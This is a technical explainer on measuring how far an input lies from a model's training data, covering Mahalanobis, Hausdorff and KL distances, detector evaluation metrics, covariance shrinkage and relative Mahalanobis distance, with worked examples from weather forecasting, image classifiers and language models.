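# Measuring how far an input is from the training data: Mahalanobis, Hausdorff and Kullback-Leibler distances and their limits

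## What it means to be far from the training data

Out-of-distribution detection is the branch of machine learning concerned with recognising inputs unlike a model's training data. A model tends to be reliable on inputs that resemble its training examples. On other inputs it still produces an answer, usually in the same format and with the same apparent confidence, but the answer may be badly wrong. Engineers working on medical imaging, self-driving cars and language models therefore try to measure how far a new input lies from the training data, and flag the input when the distance is large. Three common measures are Mahalanobis distance, Hausdorff distance and Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, all of which predate modern neural networks by decades.

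Weather forecasting provides an unusually clean example of this failure because the experimenters controlled the training set. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) trained several versions of FourCastNet, a neural network that forecasts global weather, on records from 1979 to 2015. For one version, they deleted every sample in which sea-level air pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. Lower pressure means a stronger storm, so this removed almost all cyclones of Category 3 and above. They then tested the models on Hurricane Lee, a Category 5 storm in 2023 whose winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a single day. Every run of the restricted version predicted that Lee would weaken and then slowly regain strength, with its pressure staying above 980 hectopascals; Category 5 starts at about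 970. The version trained on the full set and a control version trained with the same number of samples removed at random both predicted the intensification fairly well, about a day late. The control result rules out the smaller training set as the explanation for the restricted version's failure.

The restricted version scored as well as the others on ordinary weather, so routine testing would not have exposed the gap. Sun and colleagues also describe the model as "giving no signal that its forecast is inaccurate".

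Newer systems do much better on cyclones. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* presents a model whose training data include a global database of historical cyclones, and which gains a day or more of lead time over leading operational models for both track and intensity. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, found that the AI model FGN beat a leading physics-based system at locating about 90% of the 2025 storms they scored, though it still underestimated peak winds. The Lee forecast came from a model with a gap in its training data, so it is weak evidence about AI forecasting in general. But somebody relying on that model would have wanted a second number beside the forecast that rises when a storm is unlike anything in the training set. The question here is whether such a number exists and how far it can be trusted.

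### Distributions, support and density

The theory assumes that the training examples are independent draws from a single probability distribution, the training distribution. An input is in-distribution if it comes from that distribution and out-of-distribution (OOD) if it comes from another. Sinha, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics*, warn that the field has no generally agreed precise definition of OOD and often leaves the definition implicit. One difficulty is that the definition depends on where an input came from, but a detector has only the input, so it needs a substitute criterion.

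The support of the training distribution is the region of input space where the distribution places probability. Counting only inputs outside the support as OOD is too blunt, because the support can include extremely unlikely values. *A Unifying Review of Deep and Shallow Anomaly Detection* (Ruff, Kauffmann and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of the standard bell curve, whose support is the entire number line even though about 95% of its probability lies between −1.96 and 1.96. A value of 40 is inside the support but will never occur in practice.

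The density *p*(*x*), the probability per unit of space around *x*, works better. Ruff and colleagues call *x* an anomaly if *p*(*x*) ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is so low that the training distribution seldom produces such inputs. For the bell curve, the density is 0.399 at the centre and about 0.058 at ±1.96. Setting τ = 0.058 therefore flags the value 40, but also one in twenty genuine draws.

Outliers are rare inputs that do come from the training distribution. In an example from Ruff and colleagues where the training distribution is cats, the LaPerm, a rare breed, is an outlier, and a dog is an anomaly in the strict sense because it comes from a different distribution. A newly created breed of cat is a novelty, because the population of cats has changed. All three have low density under the training distribution, so a density threshold cannot tell them apart. Flagging the LaPerm is a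 false alarm by the definition of OOD, but it may still be useful because, as Sinha and colleagues point out, a model may predict poorly on rare inputs even when the distribution has not changed.

Distribution shift is a change in the whole population of inputs, and it can happen without any unusual input. Sinha and colleagues imagine a pedestrian detector moved to a country with more pedestrians. Each pedestrian looks ordinary and only the proportions differ, so inspecting the inputs one at a time would not reveal the shift.

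### Kinds of difference

*Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yang, Zhou and colleagues, 2021) divides shifts by what changes. In a semantic shift, new kinds of thing appear, which need labels the model does not have. In a covariate shift, the kinds of thing stay the same but their look or style changes. For example, a classifier that learned everyday objects from photographs faces a covariate shift when given paintings of chairs and bikes (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2025, *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*). For a self-driving car, *Out-of-distribution detection in 3D applications* (Li, Kang and colleagues, 2025) mentions a kangaroo as an unseen class and unfamiliar lighting or weather as a change of appearance. The division is not always clear. The same paper lists a vehicle with a large bullbar or a trailer, which is still a vehicle but has a new shape and may behave differently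 on the road.

Most benchmarks are built around semantic shift rather than changes of style. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) includes a "full-spectrum" test that groups restyled images of known classes with the in-distribution data, so a detector that flags a painted chair scores lower. The penalty is fair only if the classifier recognises painted chairs, which the benchmark score alone does not show. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) argues for distinguishing shifts more finely because they call for different responses: cleaning up the input, discarding it or retraining the model.

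Researchers also sort OOD inputs into near and far, by how similar in meaning they are to the training classes. For a classifier of dog breeds, a breed missing from the training set is near and a photograph of gravel is far. No fixed line separates the two. *Recent Advances in Out-of-Distribution Detection with CLIP-Like Models* (2025) lists the wildlife collection iNaturalist as near, while *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) uses it as far. The training set in both cases is ImageNet-1K, a collection of photographs in a thousand classes.

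### A point, a set or a distribution

"Far from the training data" can refer to comparisons between different kinds of objects, and treating the measures as interchangeable often causes confusion. Mahalanobis distance measures how far a point is from a distribution's mean, in standard deviations adjusted for correlations between variables. Hausdorff distance compares two sets, and equals the largest distance from any point in either set to the nearest point in the other. KL divergence compares two distributions by averaging the log-ratio of their probabilities.

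| Measure | Takes in | Returns | Can it judge a single input? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis distance | One point; the mean and covariance of the training data | A number of standard deviations, zero at the mean | Yes |
| Hausdorff distance | Two sets of points; a way to measure distance between points | The largest gap, in the units of that distance | Only as a set of one; the directed distance is then the distance to the nearest training example |
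| KL divergence | Two probability distributions | An average log-ratio in nats, from zero to infinity | No; it needs a batch large enough to estimate a distribution |

In their cyclone study, Chalumeau and colleagues marked the region of strongest winds in each forecast and in the reference data, then measured the Hausdorff distance between the two regions in kilometres. The measure fits because both regions are sets. Its definition also means that one stray patch of wind far from the storm can determine the result, however closely the rest of the regions match.

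The example of the pedestrian detector used abroad requires comparing whole distributions. The Mahalanobis distance may stay low for every pedestrian, but the KL divergence between the two populations reflects the changed proportions. The kangaroo example instead requires checking each frame, because one such frame in a million usually adds almost nothing to an average over all of them, even though it may be the only frame anyone needed to know about.

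### From a score to an alarm

Most detectors turn the input into a list of numbers and compute an OOD score, which is higher the more novel the input appears. If the score exceeds a threshold, the detector flags the input, and a person or a fallback program takes over.

The threshold usually comes from held-out data, meaning examples from the same source as the training set that were not used in training. An engineer might score a thousand of them and set the threshold at the 950th-lowest score, so that about 5% of future in-distribution inputs will exceed it. Using the training examples instead would set the threshold too low, because networks often cluster examples they have already fitted more tightly than new ones, and too many ordinary inputs would then exceed it. The procedure is convenient because it needs no OOD examples, but for the same reason it controls only how often in-distribution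 inputs are wrongly flagged. The share of OOD inputs that fall below the threshold depends on which ones the network encounters.

Suppose five in-distribution inputs score 1, 2, 3, 5 and 8, and five OOD inputs score 4, 6, 7, 9 and 10. A threshold of 5.5 catches four of the five OOD inputs and wrongly flags the in-distribution input that scored 8. The false positive rate is the share of in-distribution inputs wrongly flagged, here one in five, or 20%. Raising the threshold to 8.5 reduces the false positive rate to zero but catches only two OOD inputs. Lowering the threshold to 3.5 catches all five OOD inputs but raises the false positive rate to 40%.

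AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, summarises performance over every possible threshold. It equals the chance that a random OOD input scores as more novel than a random in-distribution one, so guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The ten inputs form 25 such pairs. The OOD score of 4 is higher than three of the in-distribution scores, the OOD scores of 6 and 7 are each higher than four, and those of 9 and 10 are higher than all five. The OOD input therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84.

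Published false positive rates are easy to misread because many papers use the reverse convention. *OpenOOD* (2022) treats in-distribution inputs as the positives, so a "false positive" there is an OOD input that the detector accepts. At the threshold of 8.5, the ten-input example has a false positive rate of 0% under the convention above and 60% under the reverse one. Some papers mix the two. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, names OOD as the positive class but reports the false positive rate at the threshold where the detector correctly classifies 95% of in-distribution data. Read literally, that rate would always be 5%, so the published figure presumably measures the share of OOD inputs that the detector accepts.

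A detector with a good AUROC can also be useless as an alarm when OOD inputs are rare. Half of the ten inputs above were OOD, but in deployment the share might be one in a thousand. At a threshold of 5.5, a thousand inputs would then produce about 200 false alarms and usually one true alarm, although the AUROC would still be 0.84.

Results depend heavily on which OOD inputs the tester picks. *Don't Replace, Complement* reports results for a simple baseline that treats an input as novel when the classifier has low confidence in its top answer. With ImageNet-1K as training data and a standard vision transformer, the baseline's AUROC is 0.735 on near OOD images and 0.860 on far ones. A stronger detector, built on a model that links images with text, shows a similar gap. *Mind the Way You Select Negative Texts* (2026) reports that it scores 0.842 on a near set and 0.967 on photographs of textures.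 When the training data are CIFAR-10, small photographs in ten classes, that detector scores 0.918 on CIFAR-100, a sister collection with different classes. It separates handwritten digits perfectly, but this is an easy test because digits look so different from the photographs.

### Why detectors measure distance between features

Every measure so far compares lists of numbers, but raw data are poorly suited to such comparisons. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of 150,528 numbers. Shifting the picture slightly to the left can change most of them without changing anything a viewer cares about. Ruff and colleagues show a white cat that is closer, pixel by pixel, to a dog than to other cats. Raw text is even less suitable, because a language model's vocabulary assigns each word or word fragment an arbitrary number, so words with neighbouring numbers may have nothing in common.

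Detectors therefore usually measure distance in feature space, the space of a network's internal activations. Liu and colleagues write a model as a feature extractor Φ followed by a classifier that takes Φ's output. In a trained network, Φ tends to place inputs with similar content close together, and its output is often much smaller than the input. The last hidden layer of ResNet-50, a common image classifier, has 2,048 numbers. But Φ discards information. If two inputs *x* and *x*′ have the same features, Φ(*x*) = Φ(*x*′), the distance between them is zero under Mahalanobis, Hausdorff or any other distance computed from those features. For example, a network can learn to tell cats from dogs without keeping the information that distinguishes a cat from a photograph of a cat on a phone screen, and if Φ discards all of that information, no distance computed from the features can recover it.

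This choice matters even when the inputs are plain physical quantities, as in weather models. Sometimes a crude measure is enough. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, found that the errors of three AI models in forecasting record heat, cold and wind grew almost linearly with the margin by which an event broke the local record in the training data. In April 2024, though, a storm dropped 60 millimetres of rain on the Dubai area in twelve hours, when the maximum there in the training data was 33. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*, found that two AI models predicted more than 50 millimetres five days ahead, probably because the training data included similar storms of equal or greater strength in other regions. A detector comparing forecast rainfall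 with the local record would have flagged those good forecasts. A detector comparing Hurricane Lee's pressure with the worldwide range in the training data would have missed the bad forecast, because storms outside the tropics, which have quite different dynamics, regularly reach pressures below 988 hectopascals.

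## How Mahalanobis distance is computed and used

The Indian statistician Prasanta Chandra Mahalanobis developed Mahalanobis distance to compare groups of people by measurements of their heads and skulls. In the 1920s he wanted to know how closely a sample of 200 Anglo-Indians, nearly all men, resembled about 30 Indian castes and tribes. *Anthropological Observations on the Anglo-Indians of Calcutta* (Mahalanobis, 1931) explains that the existing tool, Karl Pearson's coefficient of racial likeness, was unsuitable because it depended heavily on sample size. It could show that two groups differed but not by how much, so Mahalanobis dropped the sample-size factor. *On the Generalised Distance in Statistics* (Mahalanobis, 1936), the paper usually credited for the measure, set out the general form. The early studies measured the distance between the means of two groups, whereas a detector replaces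 one of these means with a single new input.

### The formula

Suppose each training example is a list of *d* numbers, and the examples have mean μ and covariance matrix Σ. The squared Mahalanobis distance of an input *x* is

D²(*x*) = (*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)

and the distance D is the square root of this. The matrix Σ is a *d*-by-*d* table with the variance of each variable on its diagonal. The other entries are covariances, which are positive when two variables tend to be high together and negative when one tends to be high while the other is low.

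With one variable, D is just the gap between *x* and μ divided by the standard deviation. McLachlan (1999), in *Mahalanobis Distance*, gives the example of two bell curves whose means are 1 apart. If both have a standard deviation of 1, the distance between the means is 1. If both have a standard deviation of one half, the distance is 2, because the same gap is larger relative to the spread and the curves overlap less. (Half the squared distance between two such curves is also their KL divergence.)

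The effect of correlation is easiest to see with two variables. De Maesschalck, Jouan-Rimbaud and Massart (2000), in *The Mahalanobis distance*, multiply out the matrices for this case. Let *z*₁ and *z*₂ be the two values in standard deviations from their means, and let *r* be the correlation. Then

D² = *z*₁² + (*z*₂ − *r z*₁)² / (1 − *r*²)

If the variables are uncorrelated, *r* is zero and D² is the sum of the two squares. Otherwise *r z*₁ is the value of *z*₂ predicted from *z*₁, so the second term includes only the part of *z*₂ that *z*₁ does not explain. The square of that part is divided by its variance, 1 − *r*², which is small when the correlation is strong.

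### A worked example

Suppose the two variables are people's height and arm span, each in standard deviations from its mean, with a correlation of 0.9. The point (2, 2) represents a tall person with long arms, and (2, −2) represents an equally tall person with very short arms. Both points are 2.83 from the mean in straight-line distance.

For the long-armed person, the predicted arm span is 0.9 × 2 = 1.8 and the leftover is 0.2, so the squared Mahalanobis distance is 4 + 0.04/0.19 = 4.2. For the short-armed person, the leftover is −2 − 1.8 = −3.8, so the squared distance is 4 + 14.44/0.19 = 80. The distances from the mean are the square roots of these values, about 2 standard deviations for the long-armed person and about 9 for the short-armed person.

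The same distances can be computed geometrically, which is closer to what Σ⁻¹ does with many variables. The data form a long, thin ellipse along the diagonal where height and arm span rise together. The variance is 1.9 along this diagonal and only 0.1 across it. Dividing each point's squared length, 8, by the variance in its direction gives a squared distance of 8/1.9 ≈ 4.2 for (2, 2), which lies along the diagonal, and 8/0.1 = 80 for (2, −2), which lies across it.

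With *d* variables there are *d* such directions, uncorrelated with one another. If *a*ᵢ is the offset of *x* from the mean along direction *i*, and λᵢ is the variance of the training data along it, then

D² = *a*₁²/λ₁ + *a*₂²/λ₂ + … + *a*_d²/λ_d

The inverse covariance rescales every direction to unit variance, so the Mahalanobis distance D is the ordinary straight-line distance in the rescaled space. Changing units doesn't affect D. For example, measuring height in feet instead of metres changes both the offsets and the variances, and these changes cancel.

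### The chi-squared threshold

If the training distribution is Gaussian (a bell curve in *d* dimensions), the rescaled offsets are independent draws from the standard bell curve. D² is the sum of their squares, so it follows a chi-squared distribution with *d* degrees of freedom. This gives a threshold without held-out data. For *d* = 2, the chance that D² exceeds *t* is e^(−*t*/2), which falls to 1% at *t* = 9.21.

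About 12% of ordinary people in the example would have a squared distance above 4.2, so the long-armed person passes. About four in a billion billion would have one above 80, so the detector flags the short-armed person. Checking height and arm span separately would have missed the short-armed person, because each value is only two standard deviations from its mean.

The log density of a Gaussian equals a constant minus D²/2, where D is the Mahalanobis distance. Flagging inputs with a large D is therefore the same as flagging inputs with a low density, the property Ruff and colleagues use to define an anomaly. Features from a real network are seldom exactly Gaussian, so it is safer to set the threshold from held-out scores than from the chi-squared table.

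### What changes in high dimensions

A chi-squared variable with *d* degrees of freedom has mean *d* and standard deviation √(2*d*). With two variables, squared Mahalanobis distances average 2 and small values are common. With 768 features, the representation size in several widely used language models, they average 768 with a standard deviation of 39. About 95% of ordinary inputs have squared distances between 690 and 846, and the 99% cutoff is about 862.

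Almost no ordinary input is near the mean, even though the density is highest there. Such an input would need small offsets in all 768 directions at once, which practically never happens by chance. An input exactly at the mean has a squared distance of zero, nearly 20 standard deviations below the typical value, so the detector gives a very abnormal input the best possible score. A rough analogy is the pixel-by-pixel average of a thousand photographs, a grey blur that looks like none of them. A detector could also flag scores that are too low, but the standard method flags only high ones.

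The standard deviation of 39 in D² can also hide a real difference. Suppose an input is six standard deviations from the mean in one direction and ordinary in the other 767. That direction adds 36 to D² instead of about 1. The increase of about 35 is less than one standard deviation of D², so the input passes. With two variables, the same offset would put D² far above the cutoff of 9.21.

### One elliptical cloud

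The formula summarises the training data by one mean and one covariance matrix. This is adequate when the data form a single elliptical cloud that is densest in the middle and thins out equally in every direction once the data are rescaled by the covariance. Hubert, Debruyne and Rousseeuw (2017), in *Minimum Covariance Determinant and Extensions*, formally state the assumption that the density depends only on D and decreases as D increases.

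Mahalanobis distance from a single mean works badly when the training data form two clusters. Suppose half the training values lie around −5 and half around 5, each group with a standard deviation of 1. The overall mean is 0 and the overall standard deviation is 5.1. A value of 0, which almost never occurs in training, has a distance of zero, while a typical value of 5 has a distance of about 1. The 99% cutoff for one variable is 2.58 standard deviations, so the detector would accept everything between −13 and 13. Classifiers produce this kind of data because training separates the classes into clusters. The usual solution is to give each class its own mean.

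### Estimating the covariance

The true mean and covariance are unknown, so an engineer has to estimate them from the training examples. The covariance is harder to estimate than the mean. For 768 features, the covariance matrix has 295,296 distinct entries, and the distance depends on its inverse. Inverting the matrix magnifies some estimation errors.

The standard estimate of the covariance matrix from *n* examples can capture variation in at most *n* − 1 directions. If there are fewer examples than features, the estimated variance is zero in some directions, and the matrix can't be inverted without dividing by zero. De Maesschalck and colleagues point out that redundant variables cause the same problem even when there are plenty of examples. A nearly singular matrix, with some variances close to zero, can be worse in practice because the computer returns an answer without an error. If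 the true variance along some direction is 0.01 and the estimate is 0.0001, any offset in that direction adds a hundred times too much to the squared distance.

A common workaround is to use the pseudoinverse, which leaves out the directions with zero estimated variance. The distance is then computable, but it ignores any difference along those directions.

Talur, Smirnov and Missault (2023), in *Few-Shot Out of Domain Intent Detection with Covariance Corrected Mahalanobis Distance*, measured how much a poor covariance estimate worsens OOD detection. They trained RoBERTa, a language model with 768 features, to sort requests to a digital assistant by what the user wants, using five examples of each kind of request. OOD inputs were requests of a kind absent from training. With a covariance matrix estimated from the 60 training examples, the AUROC was 0.85. When they re-estimated the covariance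 from about 30,000 examples without changing the network, the AUROC rose to 0.99. At the threshold that catches 95% of OOD requests, the false positive rate fell from 38% to 4%. The features therefore already separated OOD requests from familiar ones well. Most of the improvement came with the first 400 examples, even though the matrix still had no inverse.

Thirty thousand spare examples are rarely available in that setting, and the standard remedy is shrinkage. It mixes the estimated matrix S with a much simpler one:

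Σ_shrunk = (1 − α) S + α *v* I

Here I is the identity matrix, *v* is the average variance across all directions, and α is a number between 0 and 1. Each λᵢ moves part of the way towards *v*. In the height and arm-span example with α = 0.1, the variances 1.9 and 0.1 become 1.81 and 0.19. The short-armed person's squared distance drops from 80 to 42, still far above the threshold, while the long-armed person's barely changes. A direction with an estimated variance of zero gets a tenth of the average variance, so the inverse exists. *Covariance Estimation* (2012) describes a trade-off between the plain estimate, which is right on average but unstable, and the identity matrix, which is stable but can be badly wrong.

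Talur and colleagues compared the plain estimate with shrinkage at α = 0.1 on several collections of requests.

| Collection | Examples used for the covariance | AUROC, plain estimate | AUROC, with shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD, three broad kinds of request | 15 | 0.71 | 0.95 |
| SNIPS, five kinds | 25 | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| ROSTD, finer kinds | 60 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| CLINC150, 150 kinds | 750 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
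| CLINC150, 150 kinds | 1,500 | 0.96 | 0.96 |

The gain is large with a few dozen examples and has disappeared by 1,500, about two examples per feature. Talur and colleagues fixed α in advance, but a 2004 formula by Olivier Ledoit and Michael Wolf, which calculates α from the data, performed almost identically in these tests. A single α is still a limited correction because it moves the variance in every direction towards the average by the same proportion. In *Nonlinear shrinkage estimation of large-dimensional covariance matrices* (2012), Ledoit and Wolf found that a single α achieves most of the possible improvement when features greatly outnumber examples or the true variances are similar, and they proposed a more flexible method.

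### Outliers that hide themselves

Too few examples can make some variances much too small, whereas outliers in the training data inflate them. Outliers also shift the mean towards themselves. Because the ellipse is then stretched in their direction and centred closer to them, their own distances are not unusually large, an effect statisticians call masking.

Hubert and colleagues compare the ordinary Mahalanobis distance with a robust version on 59 Italian wines of one type, described by the amounts of 13 chemical constituents. The ordinary distance flags none of the wines, but seven clearly stand out with the robust version. When only malic acid and proline are used, the ordinary estimate of their correlation is −0.37 and the robust estimate is 0.10, because the apparent trend came entirely from a handful of unusual wines.

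The robust version uses the minimum covariance determinant method, which searches for the most tightly clustered subset containing at least half of the examples and estimates the mean and covariance from it. Outliers outside the subset then have little influence on the ellipse. Hubert and colleagues recommend more than five examples per variable, which means more than 3,840 for 768 features. They also warn that the chi-squared cutoff often flags too many points with this version.

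In an OOD detector, masking causes errors on future inputs. If the training set contains a few odd images, the ellipse stretches towards them, and new inputs in the same direction pass as ordinary. *Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection via Dynamic Covariance Calibration* (2025) addresses this problem by adjusting the covariance.

### Lee and colleagues' detector

*A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2018) introduced the method that brought Mahalanobis distance into deep learning. Image classifiers usually end in a softmax, a function that turns one score per class into probabilities that sum to 1. A simple baseline flags an image when its highest probability is low. This often fails, because an image far from all the training data can still get a probability close to 1 if it falls well to one side of the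 boundary between classes. Lee and colleagues left the trained classifier unchanged and measured distances between its features.

They first passed every training image through the network and averaged the features within each class, which gave one mean μ_c per class *c*. They then estimated a single covariance matrix for all classes from the deviations of each image's features from its class mean. One reason to share the matrix is sample size. CIFAR-100 has 500 training images per class and their ResNet produced 512 features, so a separate matrix for each class would have had no inverse. The shared matrix uses all 50,000 images, but using it assumes that the features of every class form a cloud of the same shape and orientation.

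The OOD score of a new image is the squared distance to the nearest class mean:

score(*x*) = min over *c* of (Φ(*x*) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (Φ(*x*) − μ_c)

where Φ(*x*) is the image's features. An ordinary photograph of a cat is far from the mean for trucks, but it needs to be close to only one mean to pass.

Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption algebraically. If every class were Gaussian with the same covariance, the correct class probabilities would have exactly the form of a softmax, so they infer that the features of a softmax classifier might be Gaussian too. But other distributions also lead to a softmax, so the algebra doesn't prove that the features are Gaussian. As a check, they classified test images by the nearest class mean. On CIFAR-10, this rule was 94.1% accurate, against 93.6% for the ResNet's own softmax. On ImageNet, with a larger ResNet, the rule scored 73.5% and the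 softmax 75.7%. These are good results for such a simple rule, but they mainly test whether the class means are in sensible places. Accuracy on ordinary images is weak evidence about the shape of each class's distribution at its outer edge, where a detector's threshold sits.

Two additions followed. One is input perturbation, a small change to every pixel before the final measurement:

*x*′ = *x* − ε · sign(∇ₓ score(*x*))

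The gradient ∇ₓ shows which direction of change in each pixel would raise the score. The step moves each pixel by a small amount ε in the opposite direction, which brings the image closer to its nearest class mean. This helps if in-distribution images move closer by more than OOD images do. The other addition repeats the calculation at several layers of the network, each with its own means and covariance, and takes a weighted sum of the scores. Early layers respond to simpler properties of the image, and for some OOD sets they separated in-distribution from OOD images better than the last layer did.

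Lee and colleagues measured how much each part contributed on a 34-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10, with SVHN (photographs of digits) as the OOD data. The table includes ODIN, an earlier detector that rescales the softmax and uses a similar perturbation.

| Detector | OOD images caught at a 5% false positive rate | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax baseline | 32.5% | 0.899 |
| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
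| Mahalanobis, last layer only | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| Mahalanobis with perturbation | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| Mahalanobis with several layers | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| Mahalanobis with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

The full method caught about three times as many OOD images as the baseline. The distance alone accounted for roughly a third of that gain and did worse than ODIN. The rest came from the two additions, which require choosing the size of ε and the weight of each layer.

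For the main results, Lee and colleagues chose the detector's settings using a validation set of 1,000 in-distribution images and 1,000 images from the same OOD collection as the test. They learned the layer weights by training a small classifier to distinguish the two groups. The detector had therefore been tuned to flag digits as novel before the test, an advantage it would not have with unanticipated kinds of input.

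To address this problem, they also tuned the settings without any OOD images, using adversarial examples instead. These are images like the training data, with small changes calculated to make the classifier err. They describe performance as maintained, which was true for some pairs. With DenseNet, another image classifier, trained on CIFAR-10, the share of SVHN images caught went from 90.8% to 89.6%. With ResNet it fell from 96.4% to 75.8%. For the ResNet trained on CIFAR-100, it fell from 91.9% to 41.9%, though the softmax baseline caught only 20.3%. The AUROC stayed above the baseline's in all 18 combinations of network, training set and OOD set. The method therefore does improve on softmax confidence, but its near-perfect figures depended on tuning with examples of the OOD images it had to detect.

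In the same paper, Lee and colleagues attacked the score directly by searching for images with the smallest possible distance to a chosen class mean. The resulting images looked like random noise, but the classifier assigned them to that class. The full detector still distinguished them from real photographs better than rival detectors did, in large part because of the perturbation step.

The basic method has changed little. *Box-conditional Hypothesis Testing for Out-of-Distribution Object Detection* (2026) applies it to systems that draw a box around each object in an image. It still computes class means, one shared covariance with Ledoit and Wolf's shrinkage, and the distance to the nearest mean, but it groups the training features by the system's predicted classes and needs no human labels. In *A Geometry-Based View of Mahalanobis OOD Detection*, Janiak, Binkowski and Kajdanowicz (2026)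 found Mahalanobis scores competitive on modern image models, although the same formula can work well on one pretrained network and fail on another.

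## Why Mahalanobis distance misses novel inputs, and the proposed repairs

A Mahalanobis detector can miss a novel input because the network gives it the same features as a familiar one. It can also miss an input whose features differ, if the difference doesn't raise the distance above the threshold. Most published repairs deal with differences that the distance underweights. They usually don't change the network, so they are easy to try.

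### Features the network never learned

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, trained a small image classifier on airplanes, cats and trucks, three of the ten CIFAR-10 classes. It labelled 95% of test images correctly. But when they used Mahalanobis distance to separate photographs of dogs from the three training classes, the AUROC was 0.537, barely better than guessing, because the features of dogs overlapped almost entirely with those of cats. The network could tell cats from airplanes and trucks by traits that dogs share, such as fur and a face, so training did not require it to learn what distinguishes a cat from a dog.

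Li and colleagues argue that a distance detector measures whether an input's features are far from the training features, not whether the input came from another distribution. To estimate how often the two differ, they trained an "oracle", a linear classifier that learns to separate in-distribution features from OOD features using labelled examples of both. A real detector never has the OOD examples. If the oracle reaches an AUROC of, say, 0.90 on new images, they attribute the missing 0.10 to indistinguishable features. The oracle still made errors on the harder OOD collections with features from two ResNets and two vision transformers trained on ImageNet.

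They call this error irreducible, which is a little too strong, because the oracle is a linear classifier and can only draw a flat boundary. If OOD features surrounded the training features on all sides, the oracle would do little better than chance, while Mahalanobis distance would separate the two groups easily. The oracle's error is better read as an estimate of how much the two groups overlap.

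Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, found a related weakness in classifiers of brain recordings. They altered the test recordings from two large clinical collections, for example by swapping electrodes or changing the sampling rate. Scores computed from a classifier's activations and outputs largely failed to detect the changes, though they still predicted which recordings the classifier would get wrong. Scores from a generative model trained on the recordings without labels detected the changes considerably better. Bomatter and Gouk did not test Mahalanobis distance, so their result supports the broader claim about classifiers but is not direct evidence about distances.

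### Signal lost among irrelevant directions

With hundreds of directions, random variation in the squared distance can hide a large offset in one of them. Li and colleagues measured how much this hurts detection by using information a detector would not normally have. They applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which data vary most, to the in-distribution and OOD features together, then kept the first 32, 64, 128 or 256 directions, whichever gave the best AUROC. This raised the AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. For the vision transformers, it closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle.

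Choosing the directions well requires knowing what the novel inputs will look like, because directions chosen for one kind may not work for another. The 32 directions chosen for ImageNet-OOD, a collection of photographs from classes outside the training set, made the same vision transformer much worse at detecting textures and wildlife.

Keeping only the high-variance directions would have worked in one early case, but it doesn't work for every network. In *A Simple Fix to Mahalanobis Distance for Improving Near-OOD Detection*, Ren, Fort and colleagues (2021) trained a network on CIFAR-100, used CIFAR-10 as the OOD test images, and split the squared distance into its separate terms. The OOD images had larger terms in the 120 directions with the most variance. In the remaining directions, their terms were about the same size as those of ordinary images, but there were enough of these terms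 to obscure the difference in the total, and the AUROC was only 0.75. Janiak and colleagues later recomputed the detector for a range of pretrained networks, using only the highest-variance or only the lowest-variance directions. Some networks needed just a few high-variance directions, others needed most of them, and one vision transformer got its best result mainly from low-variance directions.

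### Relative Mahalanobis distance

Ren and colleagues proposed subtracting a second distance that contains the same irrelevant terms:

RMD_c(*x*) = D_c²(*x*) − D₀²(*x*)

D_c² is the usual squared distance to the mean of class *c*, using the covariance shared by all classes. D₀² is the squared distance to the mean of the whole training set, using the covariance of all the training data with class labels ignored. The OOD score is the smallest RMD_c over the classes. In a direction where the classes do not differ, the two covariances agree, so that direction's contributions to D_c² and D₀² cancel.

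Suppose two equally large classes have means of −3 and 3 along one direction, each with a variance of 1. In 400 other directions, both classes have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. A novel input falls at 0 in the first direction, halfway between the classes, and is ordinary in the rest. Its squared distance to the nearest class mean averages 9 + 400 = 409, compared with 1 + 400 = 401 for an ordinary input. The standard deviation of these squared distances is about 28, so a gap of 8 is too small to distinguish the novel input reliably.

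The 400 shared terms cancel in the relative distance. In the first direction, the whole training set has a mean of 0 and a variance of 10, of which 1 comes from within the classes and 9 from the gap between them. The novel input scores 9 − 0 = 9, while ordinary inputs average 1 − 10/10 = 0 with a standard deviation of about 1.4, so the novel input is easy to detect. In a similar simulation by Ren and colleagues, the AUROC rose from 0.83 to 1.

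On real data, the gain depended strongly on how they had trained the network.

| Training data and OOD data | Network | AUROC, Mahalanobis | AUROC, relative |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Trained from scratch | 0.749 | 0.810 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | Vision transformer, pretrained only | 0.672 | 0.799 |
| CIFAR-100 and CIFAR-10 | The same, fine-tuned | 0.944 | 0.931 |
| Requests to a digital assistant | BERT, a language model, pretrained only | 0.755 | 0.920 |
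| Requests to a digital assistant | The same, fine-tuned | 0.979 | 0.976 |
| DNA sequences | Trained from scratch | 0.531 | 0.690 |
| DNA sequences | BERT, fine-tuned | 0.559 | 0.720 |

Fine-tuning (here, further training on the in-distribution classes) removed the advantage of the relative distance for images and requests, perhaps because it had already suppressed the features that do not help separate the classes. DNA was an exception. As the DNA network trained from scratch, the AUROC of the plain distance rose to 0.66 and then fell to 0.53 while accuracy on ordinary sequences kept improving, so using accuracy alone to decide when to stop training would have produced a worse detector.

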